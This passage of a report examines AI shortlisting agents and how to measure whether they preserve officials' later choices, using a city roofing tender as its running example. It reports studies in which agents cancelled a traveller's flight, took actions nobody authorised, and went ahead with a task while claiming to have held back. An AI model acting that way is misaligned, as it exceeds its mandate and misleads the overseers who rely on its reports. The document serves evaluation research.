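Restricting people's choices can improve the average result while leaving some people worse off. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) measured this using pictures with visual noise that people sorted into 16 categories, such as "cat" or "truck". A classifier scores each label, and the person must choose from a prediction set, which contains the top-scoring label and any others that score at least $1 - \lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ adds labels to the set, and $\lambda = 1$ includes all 16.

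The system does counterfactual harm when a person would have been right alone but would be wrong with the system. For one decision,

$$h = \max\{0,\; \text{right alone} - \text{right with the system}\},$$

where "right" counts as 1 and "wrong" as 0. The average of $h$ over many decisions is the harm rate. In the roof example, it would be the share of decisions in which the agent's shortlist turned a good choice into a bad one.

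Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision for the first time with both the full set and a smaller one, so the researchers assume that someone who would pick the right label from a larger set would also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it. Harm then occurs exactly when the person would be right unaided and the set omits the right label, so one can estimate the harm rate from unaided decisions before anyone uses the system. But the assumption isn't always safe. An official who picks the median price may choose differently when other bids disappear, even though the right bid is still there.

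A weaker assumption is that people are, on average, at least as accurate with a smaller set that contains the right answer. Researchers can test this assumption, and it held for all but the easiest images, but it gives only a range for the harm rate. Suppose people are right on their own for 77 of 100 images, and the set leaves out the right label for two of those. They are wrong on their own for the other 23, and the set includes the right label for 21 of those. The harm rate is then between 2% and 23%. With one of the classifiers in the study, the upper limit was about 23% for every value of $\lambda$, including $\lambda = 1$, where the system drops no labels and so can't do harm.

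To cap the harm rate at $\alpha$ under the stronger assumption, the designer takes $n$ past decisions that people made alone and counts how many the system would have harmed. If this number is $k$, the designer uses a value of $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{k + 1}{n + 1} \leq \alpha.$$

With 120 past decisions, a 5% cap allows up to five harmed decisions, but a 1% cap allows none. With fewer than 99 past decisions, the method can't certify a 1% cap for any system that restricts people at all. The cap also applies only on average over many samples and decisions, so one group could suffer most of the harm. For example, a filter might reliably drop the right bid for schools that need quiet work but rarely do so for anyone else.

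Straitouri and colleagues found that every system that restricted people's choices did some harm. With noisy images, which people working alone got right about 77% of the time, the most accurate systems exceeded a 1% cap on harm, so meeting the cap meant giving up some accuracy. The same pattern appeared with five classifiers and in a second dataset of people who had used the system. With clearer images, the trade-off was minimal.

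A shortlist can improve the city's overall accuracy and still make some decisions worse. Suppose officials make 60 good decisions out of 100 alone and 75 with an agent's shortlist. The shortlist may have fixed 18 bad decisions and spoiled three good ones, or fixed 30 and spoiled 15. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second the agent removed the option the official would have rightly chosen in 15 decisions instead of three.

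### Too many options

A common argument for short lists is that long ones overwhelm people. In an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, shoppers saw a tasting table with either six or 24 jams. Of those who saw six, 30% later bought a jar, compared with 3% of those who saw 24.

This effect, called choice overload, is less reliable than its fame suggests. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons covering 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged seven options and the large sets 34. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, where a positive number means more options made things worse. An attempt to repeat the jam experiment in a German supermarket found no overload. Published papers were more likely than unpublished ones to report overload.

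But the results varied widely between experiments, and an average near zero can hide real effects in both directions. People with expertise or clear preferences gained from more options. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 observations from 7,202 people and found a significant overall overload effect after accounting for the circumstances of the choice. Overload was more likely when the options were complex, the task was difficult, people were unsure of their preferences, or they wanted to save effort.

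Two experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues included are especially relevant to the official. In one, people chose from six or 30 chocolates. The larger set lowered satisfaction by 1.21 standard deviations under time pressure and only 0.08 without it, though each condition had just 21 people. In the other, people chose from six or 30 pencils. The larger set did no harm when the pencils differed in one attribute, but it had a negative effect of 0.81 standard deviations when they differed in six.

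An official who is new to roofing and has one afternoon could easily suffer from overload, while a colleague who has bought twenty roofs would probably prefer a longer list. The pencil experiment also suggests that the agent could help by presenting the bids more simply before removing any of them, for instance in a table of the three facts the official cares about most. These experiments don't show whether a short list leads to a better roof, because most of them measured satisfaction or whether people chose anything at all.

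### Which conditions a city can meet

The wildfire result depended on feedback, repeated play, an agreed measure of success and a choice set whose size was tuned to the players. The table compares the game with two kinds of purchase a city might make.

| Condition | Wildfire game | Routine gutter repairs | School roof with disputed aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure | Tiles saved | Price, and whether the repair lasts | None |
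| Feedback | Every turn | Within months | After years, and only on the chosen bid |
| Repeated play | 16,000 games | Perhaps hundreds of jobs | One decision |
| Tuned set size | 400 games per setting | Possible, but rough | Borrowed from other purchases |

An agreed measure of a good choice matters most. In the game, the researchers trained the AI to save tiles and asked the players to do the same, so a move the AI rated badly was probably a mistake. For the roof, the finance office wants a low price, the head teacher wants quiet, and the official hasn't decided between the two. A bid that looks like a mistake to one may be right for the other.

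Careful tuning can make this problem worse. Suppose the agent scores bids by price, and the quiet bid gets a rescaled score of 0.6. It stays on the list if $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.4. If the city tunes $\varepsilon$ using the prices officials pay, it counts every choice to pay more for quiet as a mistake. The algorithm will lower $\varepsilon$ until nobody can choose the quiet bid, and decisions will appear to have improved in the city's records.

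Capping counterfactual harm also requires more feedback than tuning $\varepsilon$. The city can tune $\varepsilon$ with only a score for the result of each purchase, but to cap harm it has to know which bid was right and what the official would have chosen alone. The image researchers had a correct label for every picture, whereas a city never learns how well the other 39 contractors would have done the work. It could ask a panel to review old purchases with all the bids in front of them, but the panel's judgment would then define which bid was "right".

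Some options are mistakes even when people disagree about the aims. An uninsured contractor is a bad choice whether the city cares about price or noise, and a second copy of the same bid adds nothing. The agent can remove both. It can also keep the file short without settling the dispute by including some bids that are strong on each aim and some that do well on all of them.

### Hard limits and shortlists that people can override

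Letting people go outside a shortlist can make their choices less accurate. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested this with 2,751 people, who made 194,407 predictions about noisy images. In the strict version, people had to pick from a classifier's shortlist of labels. In the lenient version, they could also choose "Other" and name a different label. People were more accurate with the strict version across the whole range of settings worth using. On their own, people were right 76% of the time and the classifier 84.8%.

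This is the best evidence here against the compromise. When people could leave the set, they found the right label outside it less often than they chose a wrong label when the set contained the right one. The researchers say this is why the strict version did better, but the failures include people who picked a wrong label from inside the set, which a strict limit would not have prevented. The relevant figure is how often people leave a set from which they would have chosen correctly.

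Let $m$ be the chance that the right option is missing from the shortlist, and $r$ the chance that someone who can override it then finds that option. Let $w$ be the chance that someone with a good shortlist goes wrong only because they could leave it. Allowing overrides improves accuracy if

$$m \times r > (1 - m) \times w.$$

Suppose $r$ is 40%. If the shortlist misses the right option 5% of the time, allowing overrides helps only if $w$ is below about 2%. If the shortlist misses 30% of the time, overrides help as long as $w$ is below about 17%. A strict limit can therefore be right for a well-tested classifier and wrong for an agent that is guessing what the official wants. Even the strict version in the experiment let people pick any label when none scored high enough to enter the set. A roofing agent could likewise hand over the full list when it is too unsure to shorten it.

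A right to override also has to be usable. Someone who suspects that the right label is missing can look at the picture again, but the official needs to know which bids the agent dropped, have time to read some of them, and still be able to hire a contractor whose bid was dropped. A one-page list of the 28 dropped bids, with a price and a reason for each, would raise $r$ with little extra work. But if the agent has already sent the rejection notices, the shortlist may be a hard limit in practice, even if the software still offers an override. Because people readily follow recommendations, a city also shouldn't take a lack of overrides as proof that the shortlist was good.

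Another approach is to let the person propose the first set of answers. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the AI then refines that set. It makes the set as small as it can while limiting how often it removes a right answer the person had included and how often it fails to add one the person had missed. The combined sets were better than those the person or the AI produced alone.

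*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends this to longer exchanges and lets users define what counts as harm. That would suit a purchase with disputed aims better than a single accuracy score. For example, the head teacher could mark the three quietest bids on Monday, and the city could define harm as the agent dropping any of them before the official has seen it.

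## How to test whether an agent preserves later choices

Researchers have built several tests of how AI systems affect people's control over their decisions, but most examine one person dealing with one system. A city that wants to know how its roofing agent affects the official's choice on Friday needs a slightly different test that covers a multi-stage workflow.

### What existing tests measure

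In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) scored 25 language models on six behaviours that they think support human agency, meaning a person's capacity to shape their own future. A language model wrote 500 user messages for each behaviour. Another model marked each reply out of ten, deducting points for each fault it found from a list.

| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
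|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for the missing information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value the user holds | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to be a partner or a personal adviser | 33% |

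The newest models in the test, such as GPT-5, scored between 62% and 81% on asking questions, while 12 older ones scored below 10%. The scoring seems sound enough, because when 468 people assessed 900 of the replies, the model that scored the replies agreed with their average more closely than individual people agreed with each other.

In these tests, the typical reply included some hesitation before recommending a course of action, even on important decisions. Each test consists of a single message and a single reply, so the model never handles anything another person will use later. A roofing agent could therefore get full marks for deferring by writing "the choice is yours" at the top of a file of twelve bids, even after emailing rejections to the other 28 contractors.

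In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that do have tools. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a conflict between two records or a failed tool. An agent passes only if it acts on the sound version and holds back on the flawed one. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that guesses can't score above 25%.

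The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. Models were much better at acting (81%) than at holding back (59%), and they were no more likely to refuse when the task would change something than when it only asked for information. In one example, seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 115 runs, the agent went ahead and then claimed to have held back, so testers have to check what an agent did rather than rely on its final message.

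But an agent can foreclose many later choices while following sound instructions. If the city asks its agent to shortlist twelve bids and notify the other contractors, the instructions are complete and consistent, so an agent that sends 28 notices acts correctly by this standard. About half the pairs ask only for a report, and a judging model decides whether the agent delivered it or declined. A report that left out a contractor's two-summer offer could still pass.

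Both of these tests use artificial tasks, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined real conversations. It used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by whether they might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements, or take over actions that ought to express the user's values. The most common type of severe case, distorted beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any type made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a city shouldn't judge its agent by how satisfied its officials are.

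For privacy reasons, the researchers examined each conversation in isolation. They also define empowerment relative to a person's situation, so someone with very few options can still count as empowered. That would include an official who understands the twelve bids and picks the one that fits their values, even if the agent had closed 28 others an hour earlier. The agent would count as disempowering the official only if it led them to believe something false, such as that the city had received only twelve bids. The official may also never talk to the agent, in which case there would be no conversation to examine.

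### Newer tests closer to a workflow

Several tests from the second half of 2026 come closer to measuring whether an agent preserves later choices. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Agents took an action that nobody had authorised in 15.2% of runs, rising to 38.8% when the request was ambiguous. Models that completed similar numbers of tasks differed by a factor of up to 4.7 in how often they did this. However, an action can foreclose later choices whether or not it was authorised, and the city may have authorised all of the rejection notices.

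*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) changes the request, or what the agent can see of the user's surroundings, while the agent is working. Average success was 63.4%, compared with 86.1% when agents had explicit instructions from the start. The benchmark scores only the final state of a simulated website, so an agent loses no points for putting the wrong item in a shopping basket if it later swaps it. That is fair for a basket, but the same scoring would miss the damage done by a mistaken early email to a contractor.

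*Seen Is Set in Stone*, a test in which reading a record can rule out a later change, measures lost options exactly. A program calculates how much each step lowers the best achievable chance of success. In worlds with a record that was harmful to read, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read it in 56% of episodes and succeeded in 67%, compared with 91% for the best possible strategy. When every record carried a note that reading it could rule out some changes, the model read the harmful one in only 1% of episodes. This is encouraging for people who design agents' tools, but the test measures the loss of the agent's own options, not people's.

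Other researchers have studied what one agent leaves for another. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points and had a second agent take over. Giving the second agent a log or notes from the first reduced its median number of steps by 20 to 59%, compared with giving it only the files. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) keeps the handoff fixed and compares different models as receivers. In both studies, every receiver has the same goal, so neither can show that a handoff helps with one goal but prevents another.

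*AppWorld-UL* (2026) puts a user with preferences back into the test. If the user asks to return "the shirt" but has bought two, for example, the agent must explain the options and follow the answer, which may change the task. Foreclosure is easier to overlook with the roofing agent because it can finish its whole job without asking anyone, while the agents in *AppWorld-UL* can't proceed properly without asking.

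None of these tests runs an agent once and then compares what people with different preferences can still get. One could build such a test from the ideas of foreclosure, effective freedom and non-obstruction. The proposal below uses invented numbers and is not an established benchmark.

### A test with hidden preferences

The tester needs a case in which the later choice really belongs to a person. *JarvisBench* (2026), a collection of tasks for agents that work alongside people, has a useful rule for this. Its developers kept a task only if an important decision became concrete after the agent had started work, and only if the decision depended on something like a preference or a permission that the agent couldn't look up. The school roof qualifies. The test then has five steps:

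1. Save all 40 bids before any agent filters them.
2. Write several preference profiles, each describing what an official might turn out to want, and score every bid from 0 to 10 under each profile. Don't show the agent the profiles.
3. Give the agent its normal instructions and let it work until the deadline for handing over the file. Simulate the contractors and the city's other systems, so that a rejection notice has consequences.
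4. Make a copy of the resulting situation for each profile. Everyone then chooses from what the same run left behind, and the agent can't adapt to each of them.
5. For each profile, compare the best of the 40 bids with the best bid that is still open.

If $X$ is the full set, $H$ is the set still open after the agent's work, and $u_i(x)$ is the score of bid $x$ under profile $i$, the loss for that profile is

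$$L_i = \max_{x \in X} u_i(x) - \max_{x \in H} u_i(x).$$

The set $H$ can differ from the list in the file because $H$ includes only bids that the official knows about and can still get in time.

| What the official might care about most | Best of the 40 bids | Best bid still open | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Quiet work | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| A long guarantee | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Work spread over two summers | 10 | 5 | 5 |

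The mean loss is 2, the worst is 5, and half the profiles show no loss. If the tester had used only the price profile, as in a test with one correct answer, the agent would have scored perfectly.

An agent's behavior varies from run to run, so the tester should repeat the whole test several times, again comparing every profile within each run. Otherwise, chance differences between runs could look like the agent's bias for or against a profile.

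### Which figure to report

Two other agents could have the same mean loss and treat the official very differently.

| Agent | Losses | Mean | Worst | Profiles unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent above | 0, 3, 0, 5 | 2 | 5 | Half |
| A second agent | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | None |
| A third agent | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 2 | 8 | Three quarters |

The third agent leaves the largest share of profiles unharmed but also causes the largest loss to any one profile. An official with ordinary tastes might prefer it, while a head teacher who needs the roof done over two summers would want the second agent.

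In *Finding Average Regret Ratio Minimizing Set in Database*, Zeighami and Wong (2018) studied the same problem for websites that show visitors a few hotels out of many. They call the loss "regret" and divide it by the value of the visitor's favourite hotel, which makes it easier to compare people who score on different scales. For the first agent above, this gives losses of 0%, 33%, 0% and 50%, with a mean of about 21%. Zeighami and Wong prefer the average to the worst case because one improbable customer can determine the worst case, regardless of how everyone else fares.

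The example also shows that counting unharmed users ignores how much the others lose. It has four users and four hotels, and each hotel is a different user's favourite, so any two hotels leave exactly half the users unharmed. But the average loss is 8% for the Shangri-La and the Hilton, and 30% for the Holiday Inn and the Shangri-La, because the users who miss their favourite do much better with the first pair.

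But an average needs weights, and these can hide a loss. If 70% of officials care most about price and 10% fit each of the other profiles, the first agent's mean loss falls from 2 to 0.8, though the loss is unchanged for an official who wants quiet work. With only a few profiles, it is best to publish the loss for each one. With hundreds, the city could report the mean, the worst loss and the profile where it occurred. The worst loss is the most useful for improving the agent, because it shows what the agent failed to consider. The mean is better for comparing two agents, provided the city can explain where its weights came from. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for human-centred agents, also recommends reporting the preservation of agency along several dimensions instead of as one score.

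Some officials will find it hard to say whether a bid is worth 6 or 7. *RRR* (2018) uses ranks instead and describes them as easier to understand. For each profile, the tester would report the best remaining bid's rank among all 40, for instance "the seventh quietest". A rank can exaggerate a loss if the seven quietest bids are almost equally quiet, so it helps to give the decibels too.

### Finding out about a dropped bid and getting it back

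The loss figures depend on what the official can discover and recover, so the tester should check these directly.

One test is whether the official can learn what the agent dropped and why. In many real systems, nobody can. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited five years of shortlisting at Barcelona's public employment service, where staff searched for candidates on a commercial platform. Nobody recorded which candidates the searches left out or how staff had chosen their search terms, so nobody can now run this test on those decisions. The records that did exist showed that averages can hide disparities. Men and women had similar outcomes overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at 79% of the men's rate.

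A list of dropped bids doesn't help if the official can't understand it. One way to check is to adapt the method Liu used to grade notes passed between agents playing text games. A reader who saw only the note answered multiple-choice questions about the game's rules, and "not in the note" was always an option. Someone who has only the official's file could answer questions such as "did any contractor offer to spread the work over two summers?" A wrong answer is worse than "not in the file", because an official who notices a gap can ask about it.

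The official can read the reasons for 28 rejections in a few minutes. With thousands of rejected items, people have to check a sample, as some researchers have done when using language models to screen scientific papers. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), two people screened 385 of 2,245 records without seeing the model's decisions, and the model had dropped only one record that they kept. In *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), the researchers had the model screen 2,497 rejected papers again and recovered 25 that belonged in their review. They then sampled 60 papers that the model had rejected with medium confidence. None were relevant, but nine had looked doubtful enough that the researchers checked all the remaining medium-confidence rejections, where they found another 12 that belonged in the review.

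A random sample is especially likely to miss rare options. If 40 of 50,000 replies to a public consultation propose an unusual scheme, a random sample of 500 replies will miss all 40 about two times in three. Searching for replies that fit none of the summary's themes would probably work better.

To test whether the official can restore a dropped bid before the deadline, someone in the official's role asks for the two-summer bid on Thursday afternoon, using only the official's own permissions. The tester records what this takes and whether the bid is available by Friday. The test can also reveal obstacles that a reversibility label can miss, such as a contractor who has stopped answering the phone.

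Suppose the official can recover the two-summer bid with extra work that lowers its value from 10 to 8. The loss for that profile falls from 5 to 2, and the mean loss falls from 2 to 1.25. But if only half of officials would discover the bid existed, the expected loss for the profile is 3.5.

*How much time and reading does preservation take?* Reading all 40 bids would take the official more than 13 hours. The tester should report the reading time next to the losses, along with any delay and the contractors' waiting time. KC and Budathoki's results show that this trade-off can matter even when one agent hands work to another. The complete log of the first agent's work saved the second agent the most steps, but its opening prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for notes. An official can't skim 87,000 characters as a language model can, so short notes are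 probably better for people.

### How the test can mislead

An agent that forwards every bid has no losses if the test assumes that the official reads them all. The test should therefore limit reading time to what officials really have. Suppose an official with four hours opens twelve of the 40 bids at random, and the best of the twelve is worth 8, 7, 7 and 6 on average under the four profiles. The losses are then 2, 2, 1 and 4, with a mean of 2.25. The mean is slightly worse than that of the agent that made a shortlist, but the worst loss is smaller.

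Padding a shortlist with near-identical bids would raise a score that counts options, but it doesn't reduce the losses here. Zeighami and Wong note that adding an item nobody would choose from the set leaves everyone's regret unchanged. When reading time is limited, padding makes the result worse because the official spends the afternoon reading copies.

Near-identical profiles are a subtler problem because the tester introduces them. If the tester adds four more profiles that all care mainly about price, and the agent serves each of them perfectly, the mean loss drops from 2 to 1 and the share unharmed rises from half to three quarters, even though the agent hasn't changed. Only the worst loss stays the same, at 5.

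An agent can also avoid losses by asking constantly. If it asks the official about every bid, it will learn what the official wants, but it will also leave the official doing much of the work. The clarifying-question test in *HumanAgencyBench* can't detect this habit, because every message in it lacks something important, so an assistant that always asked a good question would do well. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a way to measure the value of each question. An answer is worth as much as the agent's plan would suffer without it, which is zero if the same plan is best whatever the answer. The agent should ask whether lessons will continue during the work, because the answer could change which bid is best, while the shade of the felt probably couldn't. The value also depends on what the agent already knows, so a question that was useful on Monday may not be by Wednesday. The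 tester can subtract the time the official spends answering from the value of the answer.

It also helps to include cases where the agent ought to narrow the choice, as Liu and colleagues did by pairing each flawed task with a sound one. For example, a file might contain a duplicate bid, a bid from an uninsured contractor and a bid above a limit the official set. An agent that keeps all three should lose marks.

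Profiles can also be unrealistic in ways that make an agent look better or worse than it is. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) simulates customers who change their goals during a conversation, but acknowledges that they are fairly benign and often announce the change. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of real people supervising a computer-using agent, found that participants changed their minds midway, liked to explore several paths and had preferences they didn't think to mention. Existing benchmarks tended to treat the easiest path as the right answer. In one task about shipping prices, the expected answer assumed that the parcel wasn't going to a home address, because saying otherwise meant ticking a box.

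At the other extreme, a tester can give any sensible agent a terrible worst case by inventing an official who loves expensive roofs. It would be better to take profiles from past purchases and from interviews with people who have a stake in the roof, including the head teacher, because past purchases alone would miss wishes that nobody thought to pursue. The city should also keep some profiles secret and replace them from time to time. A developer who knows that the list is price, quiet, guarantee and two summers can build an agent that hands over the best bid for each and ignores everything else. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using their own scores as a target for a similar reason.

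Using language models to play the choosers adds another source of error. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 models playing the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. On an index of how closely a customer's behaviour and ratings match those of real people, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The models were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake. This made agents look more successful than they were with people. A simulated official might similarly mention a dislike of noise on Monday, whereas a real one would not think of it until Thursday, and might never ask what happened to the other 28 bids.

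Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers can overstate or understate how well an agent does with people. On tasks where an agent succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with Americans only 39% of the time, but it succeeded with people 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation. Replacing only the model that played the customer could change the agent's overall success rate by nine percentage points. The agent also did worse with speakers of African American English (39%) than with speakers of Standard American English (51%), and the simulation predicted its performance less accurately for the first group.

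The basic comparison doesn't need a simulated conversation, because the profiles already score every bid and a computer can find the highest. But this measures only the best bid available to the official, who may be tired and miss it even in a good file. The city needs to test real officials to learn what they notice, how long they take and whether they ask for a dropped bid. It could randomly assign officials to receive either the agent's file or the full pile and compare the groups, though this would show only the average effect, not the rate of counterfactual harm.

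A poor baseline, such as a rival agent that drops the same bids, can spoil even a careful test. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes this problem in a comparison of nine attempts, by people and by language models, to find relevant papers. If all nine attempts missed a paper, the comparison could not count it as missed. Seven of the 316 confirmed papers appeared in only one attempt each, always one by people. If the researchers had built their reference list from the models' results alone, the comparison would have left out those seven papers. For the same reason, someone should score the roofing bids from the original documents, not the agent's paragraphs, which may leave out the offer that would have scored 10.

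Perfect reading of the full set is also a demanding baseline, because no official would have achieved it alone. Compared with an official who opens twelve bids at random, the shortlisting agent gains 2 points for the price profile and 1 for the guarantee, and loses 1 each for quiet work and for two summers. On average it does better by 0.25, whereas it lost 2 against perfect reading. The city needs the comparison with the unaided official to decide whether to use the agent, and the comparison with perfect reading to see how much a better agent could recover.
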